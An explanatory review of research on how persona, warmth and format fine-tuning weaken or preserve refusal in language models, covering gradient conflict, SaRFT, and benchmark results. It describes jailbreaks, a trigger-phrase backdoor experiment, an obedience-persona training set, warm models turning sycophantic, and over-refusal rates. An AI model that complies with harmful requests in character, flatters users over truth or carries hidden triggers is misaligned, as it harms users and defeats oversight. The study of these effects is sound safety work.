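# Gradient conflict between persona objectives and safety behaviour during fine-tuning

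## Persona fine-tuning, refusal and what it means for gradients to conflict

Persona fine-tuning is further training that gives a language model a character, a tone of voice or a fixed answer format. Developers use it for companion apps, role-play services and assistants with a house style. They usually start with a model whose safety training makes it decline harmful requests, such as for help building a weapon. After persona training, some of these models decline fewer harmful requests, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. One proposed explanation is gradient conflict. Roughly, the change to the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) that improves the persona also makes refusal less likely.

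### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Pretraining gives the model knowledge but little tendency to refuse requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on 420 harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised by tricks such as role-play. The model gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of them.

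Developers add refusal afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the weights to make the desired answers to example requests more probable. To teach refusal, they pair harmful requests with refusals, as Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), making these pairs about 5% of an otherwise ordinary data set is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Supervised fine-tuning is commonly followed by preference optimisation, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.

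The fine-tuning method makes a large difference. When Nguyen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train the same Llama model on 16,000 benign and 4,000 safety prompts, its unsafe answers fell from 65.5% to 34.3%. With ORPO, a preference method, and a data set of 11,179 prompts, they fell to 1.2%. Both methods also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look dangerous. It refused 6.0% of these before fine-tuning, 59.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 34.4% after ORPO.

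Over-refusal of this kind suggests that models learn to refuse partly from the wording of a request. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits the refusals in safety data into a stock statement of refusal and a reason for it. The stock statements made models rely on superficial cues. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. If refusal depends partly on wording, training that changes how a model handles wording could plausibly disrupt it, although Kim and Kim did not test persona training.

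### What further training does to the weights

Training lowers a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning uses the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token of the target answer. A token with probability 0.95 adds about 0.05 to the loss, and one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69.

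The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each entry from its weight, computes a new gradient on the next batch of examples, and repeats.

Many experiments on persona training use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to each, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank-8 LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The gradient then has entries only for the added numbers, so measuring gradient conflict over LoRA weights is different from measuring it over the full set of weights, even on identical data.

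In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalise benign fine-tuning in general as minimising cross-entropy on data with no harmful content and no examples of refusal. No term in that loss goes up when the model stops refusing. But refusals and ordinary answers depend on the same weights, so a step that improves ordinary answers can also change refusals.

### Character, tone and format

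"Persona" covers three kinds of training data, and they need not have the same effect on refusal.

Character training changes who seems to be speaking and what that speaker knows and values. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of one model for each of 95 roles, using sample answers in character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona (one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease"). They had a larger model answer prompts in that character, then used preference optimisation to make a smaller model favour those answers over its own. They then fine-tuned the smaller model on 12,000 transcripts it had produced, in which it described itself or talked with a copy of itself. When asked where to buy steroids, their sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic models all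 declined, each in its own manner, so a new character can evidently change only the phrasing of a refusal.

Training for tone aims to change how answers feel while keeping their content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intent. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote each chatbot message to be warmer without changing its substance. The data set contained 3,667 message pairs, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

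For format training, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, reduced 1,000 everyday instructions to their core requests and added a phrase such as "Create a list to" or "Write a poem to" to each. The model became more likely to answer harmful requests mainly when those requests used the format it had been trained on. An average over plainly worded test requests could miss such an effect.

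### Counting refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that a judge scores as answered. The judge may be a person, a second language model or a simple search for phrases. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can respond without either helping or clearly refusing. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) asked one of their warm models for instructions in torture, and it generated an apology and a statement that it was not sure what the user meant.

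*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often compare attack success rates that do not measure the same thing, because the prompts, the judges or the rules for counting a success differ. A before-and-after comparison within one study, using the same prompts and judge, avoids most of this problem. Persona training brings part of it back by changing how refusals are worded. In one of their two safety tests, Cheung and Yang count every response without a recognisable refusal phrase as harmful. Such a judge could score a poetic refusal as a successful attack, making the model look less safe when only its phrasing had changed.

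### The first-order identity

Let T be the loss on the persona data and S a safety loss, such as the cross-entropy of refusals on a chosen set of harmful requests. At the current weights θ, the gradient of T is t (the task gradient, or here the persona gradient) and the gradient of S is s (the safety gradient). One step of size h against the task gradient takes the weights from θ to θ − ht.

For a small enough move, a smooth function changes by about the dot product of its gradient with the move. (The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) Here the function is S and the move is −ht, so

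S(θ − ht) − S(θ) ≈ s · (−ht) = −h (t · s).

The persona gradient t and the safety gradient s conflict when their dot product, t · s, is negative. Persona training then raises the safety loss, whereas a positive dot product means it also improves safety.

An example is a model with two weights, a task gradient of (3, 1), a safety gradient of (−1, 1) and a step size of h = 0.1. The dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2, so the safety loss rises by about −0.1 × (−2) = 0.2. The step lowers the first weight by 0.3, which adds 0.3 to the safety loss, and lowers the second by 0.1, which subtracts 0.1. The objectives conflict overall even though lowering the second weight reduces both losses. The persona loss falls by about 0.1 × (3 × 3 + 1 × 1) = 1.0, so monitoring it alone would not reveal the rise in safety loss.

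*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same identity to estimate how a training example affects a prediction. On a network of 240,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits, the estimate had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss at individual training steps. Language models are far larger, and two conditions behind the formula need care.

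The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but fine-tuning commonly uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each entry of the gradient by a running measure of its size. On its first step, Adam moves all weights by nearly the same amount, each in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. In the example, both weights would go down by 0.1, so the first-order change in the safety loss would be 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, even though the raw gradients conflict. Predicting the effect of a real step requires the dot product of the safety gradient with the update that the optimiser actually makes.

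The other condition is that the step is small. The next term in the expansion is ½h² times the curvature of the safety loss along t. If the safety loss curves upward at rate 1 in every direction, that term adds 0.05 in the example, so the rise is 0.25 instead of 0.2. The term matters most where the safety gradient is close to zero. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume for their theory that the model starts at the exact optimum for safety. The safety gradient there is zero, so nothing can conflict with it, but curvature can still raise the safety loss. They describe this curvature with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction of change in the weights affects the outputs.

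### An objective that nobody is training

The term "conflicting gradients" comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks together. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two task gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, or equivalently, when their dot product is negative. According to the paper, conflicts "are not detrimental on their own", since a step along the average gradient still lowers the combined loss, but they become harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply.

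That reassurance does not apply to ordinary persona fine-tuning, where the training objective includes no safety loss. The researcher computes S and its gradient from a separate set of harmful requests, and the optimiser uses neither. When persona training raises the safety loss, no term in the objective counteracts the increase. "Conflict" here means conflict with an objective that the researcher measures but does not train on, so whether the gradients conflict depends on which harmful requests and which loss the researcher picked.

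Gradient conflict is a property of two gradients at one point in training, whereas negative transfer is an outcome of a whole run. *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (2023) describes negative transfer as a model trained on several tasks together doing worse than separate models would. For a persona model, it means that persona training reduces refusal. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) offers an intermediate measurement, which takes a step on one task and then recomputes the other task's loss. This includes the effect of curvature, which the dot product of the gradients omits.

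The simplest way to include safety in training is to minimise a weighted sum, T + ρS, where ρ is the weight on safety. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual approach in earlier work on safe fine-tuning. The gradient of the sum is t + ρs. In the example, ρ = 1 gives (2, 2), and a step of 0.1 leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order while the persona loss falls by 0.8. With ρ = 2 the gradient is (1, 3), and the same step lowers the safety loss by 0.2 and the persona loss by 0.6. The choice of ρ determines how much progress on the persona is given up for safety. Other methods alter the gradients (gradient surgery) or look for Pareto stationary points, where no small step improves both losses.

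For S, Yi and colleagues prefer a KL divergence to the cross-entropy of refusals. The KL divergence from one distribution P to another Q is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as Q moves away from P. Suppose the original model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal nine times in ten, and the fine-tuned model does so six times in ten. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. This loss penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour and needs no hand-written refusals. Before the first step the two models are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. No persona data can therefore conflict with safety under this loss at the start, though it may later.

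### Three claims to keep apart

The gradient-conflict explanation bundles together three claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

Persona fine-tuning lowered refusal in one study but not in another. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 95 models to play different roles, and the average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. On the same benchmark, Ibrahim and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to be warm refused about as often as the originals. So the kind of persona matters, and probably the data and the model as well. A drop in refusal also doesn't show that the persona caused it, because fine-tuning on benign data can weaken safety too. Guo and colleagues used only 100 benign examples to raise attack success rates from near zero to as high as 85.7%. A fair test compares the persona model with a copy given the same amount of training on neutral data.

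The second claim, that the gradients conflict, can be settled only by measuring both gradients at the same weights, preferably at several points in training because the angle between them can change. A fall in refusal doesn't prove conflict, since curvature can cause one without it. Conflict also doesn't always lower the refusal rate. For example, if the safety loss on the first token of a refusal rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the probability of that token drops from about 95% to 78%. A model that always picks its most probable token would still begin with the refusal, and its refusal rate might not change.

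The third claim, that the conflict causes the fall, is the hardest to establish. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on benign examples chosen for low conflict and on examples chosen at random, and refusal collapsed to a similar degree in both cases. They conclude that conflict can be sufficient for the collapse but is not necessary. They trained on general tasks rather than personas, so the result may not hold for characters or tones. A direct test would remove the conflicting part of the persona gradient and check whether refusal survives, while holding update size and persona quality equal. Without those controls, refusal might survive only because the model's weights changed less or because it learned the persona less well.

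## Experiments on models trained to play a character

The main evidence that learning a character can weaken refusal comes from the 95 role-playing models that Zhao and colleagues trained. Their data came from RoleBench, which *RoleLLM* (2023) introduced for training and testing models on role-play. It holds 168,093 samples for 100 characters, 95 of them English and five Chinese. Each character has a written profile, answers to general instructions that GPT models wrote in the character's speaking style, and further questions and answers about the character drawn from the profile.

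Each of the 95 models was fine-tuned from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, in a single pass over one character's data. RoleBench averages about 1,700 samples per character, so one pass at a batch size of 32 takes only about fifty updates. Zhao and colleagues measured refusals on the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, a standard test set. The average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, which means the average model failed to refuse about 131 requests, up from 8.

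Over the same training, the average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, but this score is a weak measure of character. It uses Rouge-L, which counts the words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Half of the score compares the model's answers with plain reference answers to general instructions, and the other half compares them with reference answers to questions about the character. Zhao and colleagues left out RoleBench's third measure, which scores speaking style. A model could therefore raise its score by matching the length and general wording of RoleBench's answers, so the scores don't establish how much better a model played its character as it refused less often.

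The refusal figures are also an imperfect measure of safety, because the judge, GPT-4o, assessed only whether an answer explicitly rejected the question. In one published example, the user asks what would happen if they gave a parent bleach to drink. The original model warned that this could be fatal, and the model trained as Gaston, the villain of Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, replied with a joke. Only the warning is a safe answer, but neither reply explicitly declines the question. Some of the 131 unrefused requests may likewise have drawn jokes and no usable help.

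### Differences between characters

Refusal rates varied widely between characters. The model trained to play Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the Gaston model refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9%, and the model of Queen Catherine, a shrewd monarch whose profile stresses compassion and the stability of her realm, refused 94.0%.

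Zhao and colleagues do not name the test set behind these four figures. None of the four corresponds to a whole number of AdvBench's 520 requests. The most likely source is BeaverTails, another of their test sets, on which the original model refused 91.4% of requests. If so, learning to speak as Queen Catherine did not lower the model's refusal rate.

A general side effect of fine-tuning should lower refusal by a similar amount whichever character the data portray, so it cannot easily explain a gap of 70 percentage points between models with the same starting point and training procedure. The differences between characters are therefore better evidence that a persona's content matters than the average fall in refusal is.

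The test still has two possible confounds. Zhao and colleagues do not list the number of training samples for each character, and a character with more samples gets more updates. Villains' answers may also contain cruelty or menace, in which case the training is not strictly benign. When they read the Gaston data, they found that the examples their method had flagged as risky were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest. The fall in safety for villains could come from taking on a villain's outlook or simply from training on hostile text.

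In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance, written in the voice of an evil character. They trained control models on incorrect advice with no character behind it. The evil-character models scored far higher for misalignment, which the judge recorded only when an answer showed clear intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts. The incorrect-advice models scored near zero, although they lost more general knowledge than the evil-character models. So a consistent character can generalise in a way that errors alone do not. But the evil answers were harmful by design, and the score measures malice, not willingness to comply with harmful requests.

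In a second experiment, Su and colleagues trained on 500 examples in which a trigger phrase preceded a malicious answer and 500 in which the same questions, without the phrase, had normal answers. The trained trait appeared strongly when the trigger was present and stayed near its original level otherwise. A role-playing model could likewise refuse plainly worded requests but comply once the conversation evokes the character, so tests that use only plain requests could miss the unsafe behaviour.

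Milder traits also seem to affect safety behaviour. Cheung and Yang report that generic warmth training led a model to comply with harmful requests in a friendly tone, whereas training conditioned on a persona low in agreeableness produced warm refusals.

The tension also appears in the reverse direction, in how well safety-trained models play villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested this by prompting models, without fine-tuning them. General ability was a poor predictor of how well a model played villains. For example, glm-4.6 ranked first at playing villains but only tenth in a general chat ranking. Models often failed by replacing a scheming character's manipulation with shouting and open insults. The paper attributes this to safety training that penalises deceptive language more heavily than aggression. That is plausible, but a ranking of finished models cannot separate the effect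 of safety training from the effects of other differences between them.

### Ten characters on three models

For their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues randomly chose four positive, four negative and two mixed characters. They trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it to play each character, once updating all the weights and once with LoRA. The table gives refusal rates averaged over the ten characters and three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI). SaRFT is the remedy they propose.

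| Model | Original | Ordinary, all weights | Ordinary, LoRA | SaRFT, all weights | SaRFT, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.06% | 72.97% | 83.32% | 87.08% | 93.55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.31% | 81.31% | 82.96% | 91.98% | 92.93% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.10% | 91.44% | 85.69% | 95.15% | 96.98% |

Refusal fell in all six ordinary runs, but by very different amounts. When all weights were trained, it dropped 22 points on LLaMA and fewer than 7 on Gemma. With LoRA, the drop was half as large on LLaMA but nearly twice as large on Gemma.

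On LLaMA, LoRA also produced the higher role-play score, 27.62 against 26.62, so it did better than the other training method on both role-play and refusal. This could not happen if every gain in role-play reduced safety by a fixed amount. How training changes the weights evidently matters too. All three models are small by current standards, and Zhao and colleagues list the lack of larger models as a limitation.

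### How SaRFT works

Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT) first looks for the training examples most likely to weaken safety, then limits how far the model can drift from its original behaviour on them.

To find those examples, Zhao and colleagues use three versions of the same original model. One runs without special instructions. Another has a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that describes the character. The last has the character description plus a general instruction to disregard safety. Call the probabilities that these versions give to a training answer p₀, p_role and p_unsafe. Each example gets two scores:

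role score = log p_role − log p₀

unsafe score = log p_unsafe − log p₀

The method flags an example when its unsafe score is higher than its character score. Suppose the log-probabilities of an answer are −50 with no instructions, −40 with the character and −38 with the unsafe instruction added. The scores are 10 and 12, so the example is flagged. Both scores subtract the same number, so p₀ does not affect the outcome. An example is therefore flagged whenever the unsafe instruction makes the answer more probable than the character description alone does.

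The training loss is L_CE + λL_KL, where L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy on all the role-play data, L_KL is the KL divergence between the current model and the original on the flagged examples only, and λ sets the weight of the KL term. On a flagged example, cross-entropy pushes the model towards the in-character answer, while the KL term holds it near its original behaviour. The KL gradient is zero at the start, so the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, and the penalty affects training only once the model has moved away from the original.

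SaRFT flagged 41.27% of Gaston's examples, 40.38% of Freddy Krueger's, 27.23% of Queen Catherine's and 19.67% of Stephen Hawking's. Models of characters with more flagged examples generally refused less, although Krueger's model, not Gaston's, refused least and Catherine's, not Hawking's, refused most. Most of Hawking's flagged examples had few traces of the character, which suggests that sounding like Hawking did not harm safety.

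When all weights were trained, SaRFT recovered about 64% of the lost refusal on LLaMA, 82% on Qwen and 56% on Gemma, and its role-play scores stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary fine-tuning. Four existing methods did worse, including SafeInstr, which mixes in safety examples, and SPPFT, which freezes safety-critical layers. Their refusal rates on LLaMA were between 73.83% and 78.13%, and on Gemma all four had lower refusal rates than ordinary fine-tuning.

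The LoRA results are closer. SEAL, which trains a ranker to favour safe, high-quality examples, slightly beat SaRFT on LLaMA (93.76% against 93.55%) and on Gemma, but its role-play scores were about two points lower. SaRFT also reduced role-play performance, scoring 26.38 on LLaMA, compared with 27.62 for ordinary LoRA. Zhao and colleagues set λ separately for each character, model and training method, so a developer would have to repeat that tuning for every new character to get the same results.

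### What the ablations say about conflict

To check whether the flagging matters, Zhao and colleagues kept the KL term but changed which examples it applied to. When they trained all of LLaMA's weights, applying the term to randomly chosen examples gave a refusal rate of 82.86%, and applying it only to examples that SaRFT had not flagged gave 82.26%. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 72.97% and full SaRFT gave 87.08%.

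The selection adds about four points, and Zhao and colleagues present the drop from 87.08% as proof that it works. Random selection already achieves 70% of the improvement, so most of the benefit comes from keeping the model close to its original behaviour on some of the role-play data, whichever part that is. General drift would explain this at least as well as particular examples that oppose safety. The selection helped role-play more clearly, with a score of 26.91 against 25.64 for random examples.

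One of the alternatives, Bi-Selection, identifies risky examples by how close their gradients are to those of known harmful and known safe data. It reached 82.33% on the three plain test sets, no better than random selection, but did better against jailbreaks (59.10% versus 46.42%), which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. If a few role-play examples with harmful-looking gradients caused most of the damage, limiting how much the model changed on them should have helped more. This evidence is only indirect, because it depends on how well the method's reference data represent safety.

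Zhao and colleagues' experiments establish a trade-off between role-play and safety in model behaviour. They repeatedly describe conflicts between the two, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports an angle between the role-play and safety gradients. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied models trained on narrow harmful data instead of role-play. It found that removing persona-related directions from the models' activations prevented the misalignment, but removing them from the weight gradient had no effect.

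Results from ROSE, a method that acts only when the model generates text and changes no weights, suggest that role-play training made the models refuse less often but did not erase their ability to refuse. ROSE runs the model a second time with a prompt for unsafe behaviour, then lowers the probability of the tokens that this prompt makes more likely. It raised the refusal rate of the ordinary role-play models from 72.97% to 94.48%, almost the original level. It also cut their role-play score from 26.62 to 23.67, compared with 21.50 before role-play training.

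### Jailbreaks gave mixed results

Zhao and colleagues also tested the models against five jailbreaks. Ordinary role-play training of all LLaMA's weights lowered its average refusal rate from 78.80% to 46.10%; with SaRFT it was 62.48%. Ordinary role-play training raised the average from 45.60% to 47.34% on Qwen and from 30.40% to 35.94% on Gemma.

The results for individual attacks explain the rise. Cipher hides a harmful request in an encoding, and Gemma's refusal rate against it rose from 25.0% to 77.5%. GCG appends a string of optimised tokens to a readable request, and refusal rates against it fell for all three models, including from 90.0% to 71.8% for Gemma. Zhao and colleagues suggest that role-play training had damaged the models' ability to decode hidden requests. A model that cannot read a request cannot help with it, so refusals caused by this loss of skill are little evidence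 of safety. Averaging across attacks mixes this loss of skill with changes in caution, which can make a less careful model look more robust.

### The missing neutral control

The study did not include a control model trained on the same amount of neutral text. Such training can also lower refusal, as *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found for mathematics, sentiment and code data, so it is unknown how much of the average fall is due to role-play. RoleBench could supply a control because its general instructions come with both plain and in-character answers. Training on the plain answers, matched to the in-character ones in length and number, would isolate the effect of the character's voice.

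The nearest substitute is *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned the same LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data. Before this training, the model gave unsafe answers to 4.44% of 5,000 plainly worded harmful questions. The figure was 4.10% after training on questions about Singapore, 4.32% after Python code and 3.74% after science problems. On 5,000 harmful questions strengthened by jailbreaks, however, unsafe answers rose from 36.70% to 73.38% after training on code and to 57.32% after training on science problems.

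So this model does not automatically become less safe on plain requests when it learns something new, which makes it more likely that RoleBench's characters contributed to the fall. The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues used LoRA, three passes over each data set and a judge that scored harmfulness instead of explicit refusal.

### Role instructions and reminders of being an AI

Li and colleagues also ran a controlled test of a very light persona. They either added a sentence telling the model to act as a tourist guide in Singapore to every training question, or removed one telling it to act as a medical professional, and left the answers unchanged. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to plain harmful questions, first without the role sentence in the training data and then with it. "Reformatted" means that another model rewrote the answers in a different layout, and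 "AI statements" are phrases such as "as a language model".

| Training data | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, original | 4.10 → 5.42 | 21.74 → 25.66 | 4.44 → 5.06 |
| Singapore, reformatted | 3.06 → 4.50 | 24.00 → 25.98 | 4.34 → 4.28 |
| Singapore, reformatted, AI statements removed | 39.32 → 64.22 | 37.98 → 32.80 | 5.78 → 6.36 |
| Medical, original | 13.92 → 15.34 | 40.32 → 41.16 | 13.44 → 11.12 |
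| Medical, reformatted | 3.00 → 4.50 | 39.92 → 37.68 | 5.90 → 6.32 |

The role sentence made Llama-3 less safe in all five comparisons, but it made Mistral and Qwen2 less safe in only three each. Most of the changes were small. The exception was Llama-3 trained on the Singapore data without AI statements, where a single repeated sentence about being a tourist guide raised unsafe answers by 25 points.

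Removing the AI statements had an even larger effect. About 15% of the original Singapore answers, written by GPT-4, contained one. When Li and colleagues deleted these statements from the reformatted data, Llama-3's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.06% to 39.32%, even without a role sentence. They call the statements' protective effect *identity calibration*, in which training on the statements reinforces the model's identity as a language model and so preserves the behaviour it learned under that identity. Adding a role made little difference when the statements were kept.

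A simpler reading is that deleting the AI statements also removed thousands of mild refusals from the training data, because the statements usually came with an apology or an admission that the model could not provide something, such as current news. Li and colleagues count refusals as a typical form of identity calibration, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of removing refusals from that of removing reminders of identity. Both readings suggest a risk for character training. The role description that Zhao and colleagues used to score their data, which follows RoleBench's approach, tells the model never to reveal that it is an AI, and answers that stay in character would contain few refusals or reminders of identity.

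On the Singapore data without AI statements, adding the role sentence raised Llama-3's rate of unsafe answers from 39.32% to 64.22% but left its training loss at 1.17. Li and colleagues regard the mechanism as unexplained. They did not measure gradient conflict, which remains possible because equal losses do not imply equal gradients.

A medical professional or a tourist guide is also a much less developed persona than Gaston. Li and colleagues distinguish their role sentences from an earlier experiment on "identity shifting", which trained a model on a persona defined by obedience. Every training answer opened with the model declaring itself an absolutely obedient agent, and the answers then showed it obeying. Those data contained no harmful requests either, but the resulting model complied with harmful ones.

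### When character training raises refusal

The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from the GameMind Lab of the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes role-play training that had the opposite effect. The lab trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B on conversations with 25 characters, 12 taken from a novel and 13 invented for its world. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters and Qwen2.5-14B played the users, some of whom had instructions to be uncooperative or to attack the character's rules.

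After this training, the 8B model's score out of 100 rose from 81.95 to 97.74 for avoiding sensitive political topics, from 95.20 to 97.87 for refusing sexual content, and from 42.49 to 73.51 for keeping to its character and rules under manipulation. The smaller Qwen3-4B also improved on all three. However, the 8B model's accuracy at calling software tools fell from 24.83% to 12.53%. The training disrupted other abilities, so gentle fine-tuning cannot explain the gain in refusal.

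The data probably explain this result. Claude is itself safety-trained, so when a simulated user attacked, it could show how a character refuses while staying in character. The persona data therefore include examples of safe behaviour, and learning from them improves both objectives. However, the tests paired requests with character descriptions from the lab's own setting and did not include AdvBench or a comparable general set, so part of the gain may not carry over to other requests, such as those for weapons.

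*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) deliberately trains a model to adopt such a persona. The model first writes answers while following a description of a "safe role". Supervised fine-tuning then uses those answers with the description removed, so that the model takes on the role's values and manner without the prompt. The training loss is ordinary cross-entropy on in-character answers, the same loss used to train the Freddy Krueger model.

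## Experiments on warm tone and response format

A warm tone is a smaller change than a new character, because the model still presents itself as an AI assistant and, in principle, the content of its answers stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether this holds in practice.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite replies from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations donated by users, in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend. They then fine-tuned four open models on the rewritten replies with LoRA, the largest with 70 billion weights, and GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They measured warmth by using GPT-2, a small older model, to compare a reply's probability after words such as "My friend said" with its probability after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested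 the models from the end of the second pass.

### Accuracy fell but refusal did not

The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average effect was 7.4 points, rising to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. The warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning they more often affirmed what a user believed, right or wrong. When users stated a wrong belief along with the question, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals.

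Shorter replies explain little of this, since adjusting for length still leaves a gap of 7.0 points. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on a knowledge test. The most informative control was a "cold" version of three of the models, trained on the same conversations in a terse, neutral style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below. According to the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes introduced by the warm rewriting should therefore also appear in the cold data, so they are unlikely to be the cause.

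*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) objects that a model may get worse simply because the new data differ from its earlier training data. It adds a control model that Ibrahim and colleagues lacked, trained on the same data without any change in tone. The objection is partly fair. The gap between warm and cold models shows that style matters, but it doesn't show how much of the decline from the original models comes from warmth, because a cold rewrite may itself improve accuracy.

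On AdvBench's harmful requests, by contrast, the warm models refused about as often as the originals. GPT-4o judged whether each reply began to answer or showed willingness to answer, and it agreed with each of two human raters on 91.9% of a sample of 235 replies. Because this method can recognise refusals in unfamiliar words, the warm phrasing probably did not distort the count much. The training made the models less accurate and more sycophantic, but their similar refusal rate is evidence against a general loss of safety.

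The training data may explain why. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted the ShareGPT conversations into six types, including refusals, and sampled equally from each, partly so that the models wouldn't learn to stop refusing. GPT-4o then rewrote the replies to sound warmer, so the training data included warm refusals. Any reply containing "Unfortunately" or "I apologize" counted as a refusal, so many of these examples may have had nothing to do with harmful requests. Even so, the experiment doesn't show what warmth training does when the data contain no refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues also didn't add the expressions of sadness or closeness to the AdvBench requests, although sadness had widened the gap in accuracy.

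A less prominent result suggests that warmth training changed how often models declined ordinary questions. Ibrahim and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI" to exclude refusals from the accuracy figures. Of 14,000 answers to medical questions, the search found 633 for the original Llama-70B, 50 for the warm version and 710 for the cold one. For Mistral-Small, the count rose after warmth training, from 60 to 91 on medical questions and from 14 to 147 on trivia. Because the search detects only set phrases, the drop for the warm Llama could mean that it declined less often or that it declined in different words.

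### Training on disagreeable users

Cheung and Yang conclude that warmth training weakens safety, and that choosing different training conversations can prevent this. They trained four smaller models with LoRA, at a learning rate twenty times that of Ibrahim and colleagues. Their main test has 300 harmful instructions in ten categories. They call the share of these that a model answers the jailbreak rate, although none of the instructions are disguised. They use a second test of 265 prompts, 165 of them disguised attacks, to measure what they call the harmful response rate.

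Cheung and Yang suggest that warmth and compliance nearly always occur together in ordinary supportive conversation, so a model learns them as a single habit. Training on conversations with a blunt, sceptical user should separate the two, because the assistant has to stay warm without giving way. Psychologists describe such a person as low in agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits. Cheung and Yang chose this trait through a pilot in which they trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten sets of dialogues, one for the high and one for the low end of each trait. Low agreeableness gave the lowest jailbreak rate. The main experiments reuse this model and test, which favours the chosen trait, so the other three models provide cleaner evidence.

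The first experiment compared four existing data sets, each cut to 1,431 examples. EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv hold conversations about emotional situations. The third set follows an earlier method by Lahnala and others for creating empathetic data. The fourth comes from the PersonaFuse corpus and contains disagreeable users. The table shows jailbreak rates in per cent.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
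|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00 | 59.67 | 36.67 | 94.33 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.00 | 88.33 | 59.00 | 89.67 |
| ESConv | 55.33 | 44.33 | 41.00 | 84.67 |
| Lahnala-style | 78.00 | 83.67 | 79.33 | 88.67 |
| Disagreeable users | 36.00 | 43.33 | 34.33 | 51.33 |

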